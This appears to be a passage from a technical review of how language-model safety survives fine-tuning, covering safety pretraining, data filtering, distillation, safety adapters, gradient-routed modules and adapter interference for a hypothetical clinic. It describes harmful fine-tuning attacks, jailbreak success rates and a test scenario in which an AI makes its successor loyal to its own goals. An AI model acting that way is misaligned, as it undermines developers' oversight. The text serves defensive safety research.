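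The two models differ in more than their safety data, so Maini and colleagues' step-by-step comparison is better-controlled evidence that the data made the difference. The two comparisons agree in direction, but their absolute rates differ widely, so the clinic cannot assume that its own core would have an ASR of 14% or 39% after maths fine-tuning.

SafeLM's advantage is much smaller when someone deliberately tries to undermine its safety. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on harmful instructions paired with harmful answers, its attack success rate (ASR) rose above 75%, and it stayed above 60% even with SafeBeam. SafeLM's training recipe protects refusals when the model is fine-tuned on harmless data, which is the more common case for a clinic that only wants to improve the model's Portuguese.

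### Pretraining on examples of well-behaved AI

SafeLM is about harmful requests from users, but a model that acts on its own might also deceive its developers or resist being shut down. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models pick up such behaviour from training on text about AI.

Researchers pretrained four models with 6.9 billion weights each, using 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. The models differed only in the text about AI in their training data. One was trained on ordinary web text, one on web text with most discussion of AI removed, and two on ordinary web text plus about 1% of invented documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction. In one model's invented documents, AI systems in high-stakes situations behaved badly, and in the other's they considered behaving badly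 and chose not to.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one, an AI must design its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The invented documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 questions. The team held back the rest to see whether the effect would carry over to new situations. The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the bad action before any post-training.

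| Text about AI in pretraining | Scenarios covered | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the effect carried over to the new scenarios.

All four models then went through identical post-training, with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When told in the system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. The post-training data dealt mainly with misuse by users and hardly at all with deception or power-seeking. Post-training aimed at those risks might have narrowed the gap.

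The model trained on text about badly behaved AI was the worst of the four before post-training, but afterwards it chose the bad action less often than the model trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. When they added the bad examples late in pretraining, however, misalignment stayed higher even after post-training.

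Adding good examples only in roughly the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit. The team also trained a finished base model on another billion tokens, half of them good examples. After post-training, this model chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen good examples throughout. A developer can therefore get most of the effect without repeating pretraining.

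Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, reached a different conclusion about timing. They inserted short first-person comments, based on a written set of values, into about 10% of the pretraining documents. Adding the comments only at the end was enough to make models resist jailbreaks, but only models that had seen them from the start made better choices in moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training data. On these dilemmas, the advantage of starting early grew from about 4 points with a 1.7-billion-weight model to 19 points with a 3-billion-weight model trained on more text. Tice and colleagues wrote their documents around the kinds of risk their test covered, which may be why late training looked better in their study. If so, late training may work better for properties the developer can describe in detail, such as refusing known kinds of request,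 than for general values.

Tice and colleagues also fine-tuned the finished models further, on about 730 million tokens of harmless multiple-choice questions and Python programming. All four models stayed at about the level they had reached after post-training, so the advantage from the good examples remained. But the model trained on ordinary web text didn't get worse either, so the experiment can't show that safety from pretraining lasts longer than safety from post-training.

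The good examples in the pretraining data did not reliably protect the models against harmful fine-tuning. The team trained LoRA adapters on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips. All four models became broadly misaligned, giving extreme answers even to unrelated questions, and none of the four pretraining mixes consistently did better than the others. A carelessly made medical adapter could also misalign the clinic's core model, regardless of the core's pretraining data.

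### Safety reflections

Li and colleagues (June 2026) provide the cleanest comparison of pretraining with post-training, because they taught the same behaviour at different stages. The behaviour is a safety reflection, a short note in which the model judges the text it has just written.

To teach the model to write reflections during pretraining, the researchers split each document into segments of about 100 words. A small safety classifier labeled each segment "safe" or "unsafe" with a category, and the researchers inserted the label directly after the segment. After an "unsafe" label, they also added an end-of-text marker so that the model would learn to stop there. They pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of this data and used the same format in post-training. A comparison model learned to write reflections only in post-training.

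Because the model checks its answer throughout, its safety depends less on the first few words. If an attacker gets it to start a harmful answer, it can still stop at the next reflection. Learning to reflect during pretraining also made the model better at identifying unsafe answers. It identified 91% of them, against 80% for the comparison model.

Both models kept a low attack success rate after fine-tuning on harmless maths data. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned them on harmful examples, the reflections learned only in post-training soon disappeared, while those learned in both pretraining and post-training lasted much longer. This experiment therefore gives little reason to include reflections in pretraining if the model will be fine-tuned only on harmless data.

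These results also depended on help from the company running the model. Li and colleagues assumed that customers would fine-tune through the company's service, which would mix about 30 examples from the model's post-training data into the customer's data and prompt the model to begin each answer with a reflection. Removing both measures raised the ASR of the model with pretrained reflections from 0% to 20.75% after harmless fine-tuning, and from 7% to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning. Anyone who downloads an open-weight core can leave both measures out, and the clinic might do so because nobody told it about them.

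### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

All the methods described so far try to make a model behave well with what it knows. Data filtering removes a subject from the pretraining text so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out biology that could help someone make a biological weapon.

The filter works in two stages. A program first searches for technical terms on a blocklist, and about 92% of documents contain too few of them to need further review. A classifier then checks the rest to identify which to remove. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model. The strictest version of the filter skips the classifier and removes every document the blocklist flags.

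Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on text with and without material on dangerous topics, then gave them multiple-choice questions about those topics. On questions chosen to be hard to guess, the unfiltered model scored 43.6% and one filtered model scored 33.9%, while random guessing would score 25%. On a broad test of general knowledge, the unfiltered model scored 45.7% and the filtered one scored 44.7%.

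The filtered models did not regain the missing knowledge when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a dangerous subject, quickly stopped working under the same harmless fine-tuning. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text on the dangerous topics, over ten times as much as the post-training methods withstood. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this is still not a lot of training, and that collecting good data might be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than training for longer.

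Filtering fails if someone gives the model the knowledge that was removed. When the team put a passage containing the answer in front of the question, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking prevented this more effectively, and a model with both safeguards resisted more kinds of attack than a model with either one. But no combination held up when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. If the clinic connects its assistant to a search engine, the assistant can use whatever the search returns, although a user with the same search engine could read those pages anyway.

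The same weakness can help a provider restrict what some users can access. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider could keep the dangerous material in a separate database and let the model consult it only for trusted users. Other researchers have tried to keep such knowledge in a removable module inside the model.

Filtering also works less well for behaviour than for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested a model that Maini and colleagues had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. It resisted harmful fine-tuning only slightly better than an unfiltered model, and it was easier to mislead with a few examples of harmful answers in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers can remove precise facts because they appear in only a few documents, while a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to comply from almost anywhere. This is still a hypothesis,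 but it fits the SafeLM result that training on harmless text alone weakened refusals.

A model can also work out dangerous facts from harmless ones. Li and colleagues tested this in an artificial world of invented drugs and effects. They classed "drug B leads to heart failure" as acceptable, because a patient may need to know a side effect, but classed it as harmful to name a drug when asked for one that causes heart failure. They removed all the harmful statements from the training text and kept the side effects. After harmless fine-tuning, the model still gave harmful answers 43% of the time, because it could reverse what it knew about side effects. Removing all mention of dangerous effects brought that rate close to zero but cut accuracy on ordinary questions from 73% to 54%. These were tiny models in a simplified world, but the clinic has the same difficulty, because its patients need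 to know about side effects.

### Retraining and lower general ability

Safety from pretraining is expensive to add or change. Each of Tice and colleagues' training runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, even though the models were far smaller than the leading ones. The clinic can't do this itself, so it has to choose a core whose developer has already done it. If the developer later finds a mistake in the filter or wants to cover another subject, it has to repeat at least part of the pretraining. When the clinic replaces its core, it keeps the protection only if the new core's developer did the same work.

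The evidence is mixed on whether training safety into the core model lowers its general ability. Maini and colleagues found no loss: their model averaged 42.8% on nine tests when trained on raw web text and 42.9% when trained with rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons. Sam and colleagues found no clear loss from starting the SafeLM data earlier. Tice and colleagues' models lost 2 to 4 points on average across seven tests. Shang and colleagues reported by far the largest gap, with SafeLM averaging 27.42% on four tests, compared with 48.00% for SmolLM2.

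Most of that last gap probably has little to do with safety. SmolLM2 solved 31.8% of the GSM8K maths problems and SafeLM solved 5.3%, but the model that Maini and colleagues trained on raw web text, with no safety data, solved only 7.0%. SmolLM2 is a much stronger model than either of them. Still, someone who wants pretrained safety today may have to accept a weaker model, because few developers have released models trained this way.

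Over-refusal seems to be a smaller concern. Maini and colleagues found no increase in refusals when they tested harmless requests that sound alarming, although they mention a modest effect in their paper's introduction. Sam and colleagues found that models that started training on the safety data earlier complied with more harmless requests.

### Distilling safety into another model

In October 2026, Shang and colleagues proposed a way to avoid both drawbacks. They copied SafeLM's safety into stronger models by distillation, which trains one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher).

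The student, an ordinary SmolLM2, writes its own answer to a prompt taken from the SafeLM training data. At each word, the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to choose each possible next word, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The measure of distance between them is

KL(p‖q) = sum over possible words of p × log(p/q)

where p is the student's probability for a word and q is the teacher's. If the student gives a harmful word a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.01, that word alone adds 0.6 × log(60), or about 2.5. A word to which both give the same probability adds nothing. To keep the student useful, Shang and colleagues gave this safety objective 70% of the weight in training and gave ordinary instruction training the other 30%.

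They then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K. General ability in the table is the average score on four tests before that fine-tuning.

| Model | ASR before | ASR after | Rise in points | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM | 0.16% | 0.80% | 0.64 | 27.42% |
| SmolLM2, safety post-training only | 2.58% | 14.16% | 11.58 | 48.00% |
| SmolLM2, distilled from SafeLM on its own answers | 0.16% | 5.16% | 5.00 | 48.20% |
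| SmolLM2, distilled from SafeLM on SafeLM's answers | 0.31% | 15.47% | 15.16 | 46.51% |
| SmolLM2, distilled from a post-trained teacher | 1.78% | 15.82% | 14.04 | 48.12% |

Distillation on the student's own answers cut the rise in ASR after maths fine-tuning from 11.58 points to 5.00, and the student kept its general ability. This result required both the student's own answers and a teacher whose safety did not come only from post-training. A student that learned from SafeLM's answers instead saw only good answers, so the teacher never corrected the student's own mistakes. When the teacher's safety came only from post-training, the student's refusals wore off as easily as the teacher's. All three distilled students had a low ASR before the maths fine-tuning, so the differences between them again appeared only in the test afterwards.

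The method also worked on larger models from another family, but less well. After maths fine-tuning, a Llama model with 3 billion weights had an ASR of 11.57% with distillation and 18.74% with post-training alone. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the rates were 11.86% and 16.66%.

Safety distilled from SafeLM withstood harmful training data less well than SafeLM's own safety. Shang and colleagues replaced part of the maths data with harmful questions and answers. When 10% of the data was harmful, the distilled SmolLM2 had an ASR of 51.0% on a separate set of harmful questions, compared with 57.4% for post-training alone. At 20% and above, the distilled model no longer had an advantage. SafeLM itself had an ASR of only 23.2% when 20% of the data was harmful.

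Gaps in one model's knowledge can pass to another model in a similar way. Shang and colleagues used one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models to train Zephyr, a 7-billion-weight model, to lose its knowledge of dangerous biology. After maths fine-tuning, Zephyr's score on questions about that subject rose only from 31.3% to 32.0%. With an ordinary unlearning method instead, the score rose from 28.1% to 36.3%, although that method preserved more of the model's general ability.

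Shang and colleagues had only one safety-pretrained teacher for refusals, and they have not yet tested changes such as model merging. The models in these pretraining experiments are also small, with at most 6.9 billion weights, and the largest distilled student had 8 billion. Results for much larger models are hard to predict. Minder and colleagues found that the benefit of starting early grew with model size and training data. Li and colleagues found that reflections learned in pretraining kept their advantage up to 4 billion weights, but that models which learned them only in post-training quickly got better at judging safety as model size increased.

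## Putting safety in adapters and removable modules

Changing what a core refuses usually means retraining it, and changing what it knows can mean repeating part of its pretraining. Replacing a small module takes much less compute. Developers can put a safety function in the module, such as an adapter that makes the core refuse harmful requests, or they can put a dangerous capability there, so that removing the module makes the system safer.

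### Adapters that read the core without changing it

Post-training adds no computation when a model runs, but to update the model's refusals, a developer has to retrain and redeploy the whole model. A separate classifier is easier to update, but it adds computation to every answer. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (Krishna, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt at Apple to avoid this tradeoff. Disentangled Safety Adapters (DSA) are small networks that run beside the core and take its internal activations as input.

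A disentangled adapter works from a copy of the core's activations, leaving the core's own weights and activations unchanged. LoRA, by contrast, changes the core's weight matrices and therefore every activation that follows.

One kind of disentangled adapter is a classifier:

s = S(h(x, y); φ)

Here x is the user's message, y is the core's answer, h(x, y) is the set of activations the core produced while processing both, and φ is the adapter's weights. The result s estimates whether the exchange is safe. The adapter can be tiny because the core has already done most of the processing needed to interpret the text.

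Krishna and colleagues built three versions for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights. The simplest is an activation probe, which applies logistic regression to the core's activations. Another is a stack of small layers that takes activations from every layer of the core. The most complex is a side network, a copy of the core shrunk to 25 million weights, which also takes activations from every layer. For comparison, the team trained two ordinary classifiers that use only the text as input, one with 25 million weights and one with 7 billion.

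The scores below are AUCs. An AUC is the chance that a classifier rates a random unsafe example as more dangerous than a random safe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Classifier | Extra computing | Hate speech | Unsafe requests | Unsafe answers | False claims in summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, 25 million weights | under 1% | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Activation probe | under 1% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
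| Stack of small layers | under 1% | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Side network | under 1% | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Separate, 7 billion weights | 100% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

The side network did about as well as a classifier 280 times its size. Krishna and colleagues do not claim it did better, because they may not have found the best way to train the large classifier. The core's activations helped most in detecting false claims in summaries, where the small separate classifier was not much better than guessing.

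### Steering answers with a side network

A disentangled adapter can also change the core's answers. Before a language model picks its next word, it gives every possible word a score, called a logit. The adapter calculates its own logits, and the system mixes the two sets:

logits = λ × (core's logits) + (1 − λ) × (adapter's logits)

Suppose that, after a harmful request, the core gives "Sure" a score of 3 and "Sorry" a score of 1, while the adapter gives them 0 and 5. With λ = 0.5, "Sure" gets 1.5 and "Sorry" gets 3, so the answer will probably open with an apology. With λ = 0.8, "Sure" gets 2.4 and "Sorry" gets 1.8, so the model will probably comply. An operator can change λ at any time without retraining.

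Krishna and colleagues tested this on Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights that had been trained to be helpful but had received no explicit safety training. They used the StrongREJECT benchmark to measure how much specific and convincing help the model gave with forbidden requests, and MT-Bench to measure the quality of its ordinary conversation.

| Method | Fall in StrongREJECT score | MT-Bench score kept | Extra computing |
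|---|---|---|---|
| Safety fine-tuning with LoRA | 93% | 90% | none |
| Side network, λ = 0.4 | 45% | 91% | under 1% |
| Retrained copy of the last two layers | 86% | 92% | about 6% |
| Side network, only for requests classed as unsafe | 93% | 98% | under 2% |
| Copy of the last two layers, only for requests classed as unsafe | 83% | no clear loss | under 8% |

The side network was too small to write good answers by itself, so using it for every request worked badly. The system did much better when a DSA classifier checked each request first. If the classifier judged a request safe, the system set λ to 1 and the core answered alone. Otherwise, it set λ to 0 and the side network answered instead. But useless answers also score low on StrongREJECT, so part of the 93% fall may come from poor writing instead of refusals.

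This design depends heavily on the classifier. If it misses a harmful request, a core with no safety training answers it. If it wrongly flags a parent's question about paracetamol, the parent gets a refusal or a poor answer. The clinic would need to measure over-refusal separately, because MT-Bench consists of ordinary conversation tasks and would hardly show it.

Each adapter also works with only one core, because it was trained on that core's activations. Krishna and colleagues kept the core fixed throughout. A DSA classifier may still work after the core is fine-tuned, since a model fine-tuned to accept harmful requests still represented them internally as harmful. But the clinic would have to check this with its own core.

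### SafeGene's reusable safety adapter

In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) made a LoRA adapter that restores refusals after someone fine-tunes a model for a new task. The same adapter is meant to work for successive tasks.

To make the adapter, they start with a safe model and fine-tune a copy of it on 320 harmful examples, which damages the copy's refusals. They then attach a rank-64 LoRA adapter to the damaged copy and train it by distillation, with the safe model as the teacher. The training objective is

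loss = (error on safe answers to harmful requests) + (distance from the teacher's word probabilities) + 0.5 × (error on harmless requests)

Only the adapter's weights change during this training, so the adapter has to learn whatever makes the damaged copy refuse again, without making the copy worse at harmless requests.

Next, Wang and colleagues discard the parts of the adapter that seem least useful for safety. For each layer, they measure the average size of the activations on harmful and on harmless text and calculate

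contrast = (average on harmful text) − γ × (average on harmless text)

where γ sets how much a strong response to harmless text counts against the layer. They keep the adapter's weights in the 70% of layers with the highest contrast. In tests on a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights, this gave fewer harmful answers and better task accuracy than keeping every layer, while discarding more of them made the model less safe.

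The last step adapts the module to each target model. The adapter's matrices stay fixed, but each remaining layer gets one adjustable number, α:

W' = W + α × BA

where W already includes the target model's training for its task. Every α starts at 1, and a short training run adjusts them using 64 harmful requests and 64 harmless examples from the task. A penalty keeps them close to 1. In a core with 28 layers, about 20 numbers would change. This step makes only a small difference. On one set of harmful requests it lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 1.0 to 1.6 points compared with leaving every α at 1, so most of the benefit comes from the adapter itself.

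Wang and colleagues tested five models with between 1.5 and 9 billion weights. They fine-tuned each separately on four tasks, including sorting news stories and answering yes-or-no questions. The average attack success rate was 32.2% for the original models, 39.9% after fine-tuning and 28.4% after adding SafeGene. Task accuracy stayed at about 90%. The reduction in attack success rate ranged from 4.4 points for Llama 3 to 21.5 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model.

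These rates depend heavily on which judge scores the answers. The main judge, a model trained to moderate content, classified about 43% of the fine-tuned 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model's answers as harmful. A different judge classified only 80 of 2,400 sampled answers from the same model as harmful, or about 3%, and adding SafeGene reduced that count to 11. SafeGene lowered the harmful rate under both judges, but their rates for the model without it differed more than tenfold. The clinic's own ASR is comparable with a published one only if the same judge produced both.

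SafeGene modules have limited reusability. Wang and colleagues made a separate module for each of the five models and reused it across that model's four tasks. They did not move a module between models of different sizes, and the method needs models with compatible architectures. If the clinic's vendor released a better medical adapter for the same core, the clinic could keep its safety module and readjust the α values. The clinic would need a new module if it switched to a larger core.

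Over-refusal is also an open question. All four tasks have short, fixed answers, so a model could keep its accuracy on them and still refuse patients who ask about doses. Wang and colleagues recommend checking for this before using SafeGene in a high-risk setting.

### Putting the dangerous capability in a module

The opposite approach is useful when some users need a capability that others shouldn't have. Filtering the pretraining data can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, but it does so for every user. A developer who wanted one model for virologists, another for nuclear physicists and a third for the public would have to pretrain three times.

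Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose getting all these versions from one training run. Their method is called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward block, a small network that processes the activations for each word. GRAM adds several smaller blocks beside it, one for each restricted subject. The output of the combined layer is

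h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

where h_in is the layer's input, E₁ is the main block, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is an on/off indicator, either 1 or 0, and m₁ is always 1. Suppose the four modules hold virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code, in that order. A provider could serve the public with (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and a vetted virology laboratory with (1, 1, 0, 0, 0).

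The switches are useful only if the knowledge is in the modules. During training, a calculation called the gradient determines how each weight should change. Gradient routing uses the label on a piece of text to decide which weights that text can change. When GRAM trains on a virology paper, the virology module and the rest of the model predict the next word together. The module always learns from the paper, but in the main experiments, the rest of the model learned from only half of the restricted text.

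The rest of the model learns from every batch of general text. The training program also switches on a randomly chosen module for about one in five of these batches, so that the model gets used to working both with and without modules.

### How well GRAM removes a subject

Roland and colleagues measured how well a model predicts text on each subject, using a compute ratio:

compute ratio = (training steps an ordinary model needs to predict equally well) / (all the ordinary model's training steps)

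The ordinary model trains on everything, including the restricted subjects. A ratio of 1 means the tested model predicts the text as well as the fully trained ordinary model, and 0.5 means it does only as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training. The ratio should be near 1 for general text and for subjects the provider wants to keep, and low for subjects the provider has removed.

The first experiment used a model with 26 million weights, trained on two million children's stories, with four of the 48 story topics placed in modules. One prompt was about a boy called Samuel who hears a strange whirring sound outside his home. He meets a small glowing alien when the module for alien encounters is on, but sees tiny robots working in the fields when it is off.

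The experiments compared GRAM with five other methods, including data filtering, LoRA branches and MaxEnt. Data filtering trained a separate model for each combination of topics. The LoRA branch method trained a core on general text only, froze it, and then trained a LoRA adapter for each restricted topic. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that makes a finished model's predictions about the restricted text as uncertain as possible.

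| Method | General text | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA branches | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The last column shows the results after the researchers fine-tuned each model on a few stories about the removed topics. GRAM behaved almost exactly like filtering. The model treated with MaxEnt recovered nearly everything, which suggests that the method had hidden the knowledge without removing it. Even filtered models scored 0.78 on topics they had never seen, because predicting a story about aliens mostly requires knowledge of ordinary English.

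The result depends on how much of the restricted text reaches the core. When Roland and colleagues let the core learn from all of it, the ratio for removed topics rose to 0.89, and to 0.97 after fine-tuning, so switching off the modules achieved little. The core also came to depend on the modules when a random one was on for every general story, and its score on general text without them fell to 0.79.

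The more realistic test trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. The restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Each subject made up about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total, and each module had 49 million weights. GRAM and the LoRA branches again produced results close to those of filtering, both for the subjects they kept and for those they removed. Filtering needed five times as much computing power because it required training five models. Fine-tuning again reversed most of MaxEnt's effect.

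Roland and colleagues then relaxed the unrealistic assumption that every document has a correct label. They removed half the labels and repeated the experiment with 400 million weights. Filtering and the LoRA branches had to treat unlabelled text as general text, so the core learned the restricted subjects anyway. Both methods scored 0.85 on removed subjects, while GRAM scored 0.60. GRAM trained on unlabelled text with all its modules on. Roland and colleagues think that a module already specialising in virology absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers. Real pretraining data is never perfectly labelled, so this may be GRAM's biggest practical advantage over filtering.

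### Limits of the GRAM experiments

The fine-tuning attack used only about half a million tokens for each removed subject, although they could be repeated up to 200 times. O'Brien and colleagues had tested their filtered models with about 300 million tokens, 600 times as much text. Roland and colleagues say their test represents a limited attacker and that more data or computing power should restore part of the removed knowledge, even in filtered models. The experiments therefore show that GRAM resists a light attack about as well as filtering does.

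The team also trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. With only the virology module switched on, larger models fell further behind an ordinary model of the same size on the three removed subjects, and fine-tuning recovered less of the difference. But the fine-tuning data stayed at half a million tokens while the training data grew, so it fell from about 1.3% of a subject's training text at 800 million weights to about 0.2% at 5 billion. Some of the added resistance therefore probably reflects a relatively weaker attack. The two largest sizes also had only one training run each.

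A larger model can have a lower compute ratio than a smaller one and still perform better on the removed subjects. Roland and colleagues point out in a July 2026 blog post that this was true of their models. They also call the work preliminary and say that Anthropic, which collaborated on it, has not applied it to its production models.

Nobody yet knows how GRAM interacts with post-training. The models in these experiments only predicted text and had not learned to follow instructions. If a developer later trained such a model on question-answering examples that included virology, the core might learn some of the virology that pretraining had kept out of it. Roland and colleagues say that post-training could strengthen or weaken the separation.

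Some subjects will also be hard to separate, such as the drug interactions that patients need to know about and a poisoner could use.

### Why stacked adapters interfere

Both approaches become harder to predict when several modules run at once. With two LoRA adapters attached, a layer's output for an input x is

W'x = Wx + B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x

Suppose a developer trains adapter 1 for safety, so that Wx + B₁A₁x leads to a refusal whenever a request is harmful. Adding adapter 2 introduces the term B₂A₂x, which can weaken that refusal because ordinary training does not keep this term near zero on harmful requests.

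A small example shows what can go wrong. The input has two numbers, which measure how harmful and how medical a request is. The output also has two, which measure how much medical knowledge the model uses and how strongly it leans towards refusing. The safety adapter adds 1 to the refusal number when a request is harmful. The medical adapter adds 1 to the medical knowledge number when a request is medical, but it also subtracts 0.8 from the refusal number, because every question in its training examples was answered.

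| Request | Input | Change from both adapters | Lean towards refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, not medical | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Medical, harmless | (0, 1) | (1, −0.8) | −0.8 |
| Harmful and medical | (1, 1) | (1, 0.2) | 0.2 |

The safety adapter still works perfectly on harmful requests unrelated to medicine, but it has lost most of its effect on harmful medical requests, the kind the clinic is most likely to get. Testing with a standard set of harmful prompts about bombs and burglary would not reveal this loss.

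A real model's many layers complicate the interference further. Once adapter 2 changes the output of one layer, every later layer gets different input, so adapter 1 receives activations unlike those it was trained on. The sum of the two terms describes the interference in a single matrix, but the effect on the whole model can be larger or smaller.

### What experiments on stacking found

In the GRAM experiments, Roland and colleagues ran the 800-million-weight model with only the virology module on, then with all four modules on. GRAM predicted virology text equally well both times, even though it had never trained with all its modules on. With the LoRA branches, turning on all four instead of one made performance worse on every subject. They don't have a clear explanation for the difference. If the GRAM result holds up, one training run with four modules provides sixteen usable combinations.

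A model with stacked adapters can also fail to combine the facts each one was trained on. Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Pause Recycling LoRAs and Prioritize Mechanisms to Uncover Limits and Effectiveness*, trained one adapter on facts about who is married to whom and another on where people live. They then asked the model where a person's spouse lives, which requires a fact from each adapter. Accuracy stayed below 10%, whether they averaged the adapters or used a method that chooses between them for each input. Larger models did no better with these two adapters. Accuracy improved only after the team added a third adapter trained on the combined question, and this did not always help the smaller models.

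Chen and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a simplified single-layer model. Each adapter changes the model's response to its own kind of question. A question that combines two kinds partly resembles each, so the summed adapters mix two answers instead of using one fact to look up the next. The proof does not cover full-sized models, but their experiments with models of up to 70 billion weights agree with it.

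This work was about facts, not refusals, but the clinic could run into the same problem. Suppose the medical adapter was trained on a new brand name for a powerful sedative, and the safety adapter was trained to refuse requests for help secretly sedating someone. If a user asked how to slip someone the drug and used only its brand name, the model would refuse only if it combined what it had learned from both adapters. The clinic's test prompts should therefore include harmful requests that use terms from the medical adapter's training.

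In *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write*, Li and colleagues tried to control interference by deciding which adapters may affect which. For two adapters, their method replaces the plain sum with

B₁G₁₁A₁ + B₁G₁₂A₂ + B₂G₂₁A₁ + B₂G₂₂A₂

where each G is a small matrix. Setting G₁₁ and G₂₂ to the identity and the other two to zero gives the ordinary sum. When adapter 2 joins, the method fixes G₁₂ at zero, so that adapter 2's inputs can't change what adapter 1 contributes. It then trains only G₂₁ and G₂₂, which let the new adapter make use of the inputs that the old one detects.

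In 32 sequences that added one skill at a time, their method beat the best alternative 24 times, and all eight losses were on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The best alternative changed from case to case, so the clinic couldn't look up the right method.

The rule is appealing for safety because a safety adapter that joined first would keep its own contribution. But the new adapter's contribution is still added to the same total, as in the medical example above, and could cancel the safety adapter's. Li and colleagues tested only task skills, so it is unclear how well the rule would preserve refusals.

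### Adapters that do nothing outside their subject

A more promising way to limit interference is to train each adapter to have almost no effect on anything outside its own subject. *PALETTE* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this with adapters that let verified professionals ask about subjects the core normally refuses to discuss. For example, a vaccine researcher might get the biology adapter. The provider keeps the adapters on its own servers and loads them only after checking who the user is.

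Tan and colleagues found they could add such adapters together without further training. With the adapters for two subjects loaded, the model refused only 6.6% of requests on one and 12.2% on the other, and it largely kept its refusals on other subjects. A provider could therefore train one adapter per subject instead of one for every combination a user might need.

The mathematics explains why this can work. For a request outside every adapter's subject, the size of the total change is at most the sum of the individual changes:

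‖B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x + … + B_N A_N x‖ ≤ ‖B₁A₁x‖ + ‖B₂A₂x‖ + … + ‖B_N A_N x‖

If each of three adapters changes such an input's result by no more than 0.02, the three together change it by no more than 0.06. Ordinary adapters can each cause large changes, so the bound is of little use for them. Tan and colleagues stress that the bound applies to one matrix and that training encourages small changes but does not guarantee them. They conclude that the combined model still needs to be tested.

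Closely related subjects are the main difficulty. With only the chemistry adapter loaded, a Llama model refused 75% of sensitive biology questions, down from 93%, but still refused almost all cybersecurity questions. Tan and colleagues also found that the model refused fewer requests in a neighbouring subject when they left that subject out of the adapter's training. An adapter can therefore affect related subjects that its developer forgot to include.

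The same idea could protect a safety adapter. If the developers of the clinic's medical and language adapters had trained them to leave the core's response to harmful requests unchanged, those adapters would interfere much less with the safety adapter. The clinic can't add this property by changing a setting, so if the developers didn't include it in training, the clinic has to train new adapters.

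There is little direct evidence about stacks that contain several safety adapters. Krishna and colleagues combined at most two modules, a classifier and an adapter that steers answers, both designed for the same unchanged core. Wang and colleagues added one safety adapter to one task adapter and readjusted it each time. Tan and colleagues summed several adapters, but theirs relax refusals instead of strengthening them. None of these experiments tested a combination like that of a clinic using a safety adapter, a medical adapter and a language adapter from three independent developers. The clinic has to test the exact stack it plans to run. Testing each adapter separately isn't enough, especially since an attacker can design components that are unsafe only in combination.

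### When a module is missing

Modules go missing for ordinary reasons. An engineer leaves a file out of a release, a server fails to load it, or a new core no longer supports it, as happened when Apple stopped supporting adapters for its on-device model. The effect of losing a module depends on what it contained.

| Module | What it contains | The system without it |
|---|---|---|
| DSA steering adapter | The ability to refuse | Answers as the core would alone |
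| SafeGene | A repair to the core's refusals | Keeps only the refusals that survived fine-tuning |
| GRAM module | Restricted knowledge | Lacks most of that knowledge |
| PALETTE adapter | Permission to discuss a subject | Refuses as usual |

In Krishna and colleagues' experiment, the best safety adapter cut the StrongREJECT score, a measure of harmful responses, by 93%, so losing it would make the score about fourteen times as high. Conversation quality would go up slightly, so patients would notice nothing wrong, and the clinic might learn of the problem only after someone got a harmful answer.

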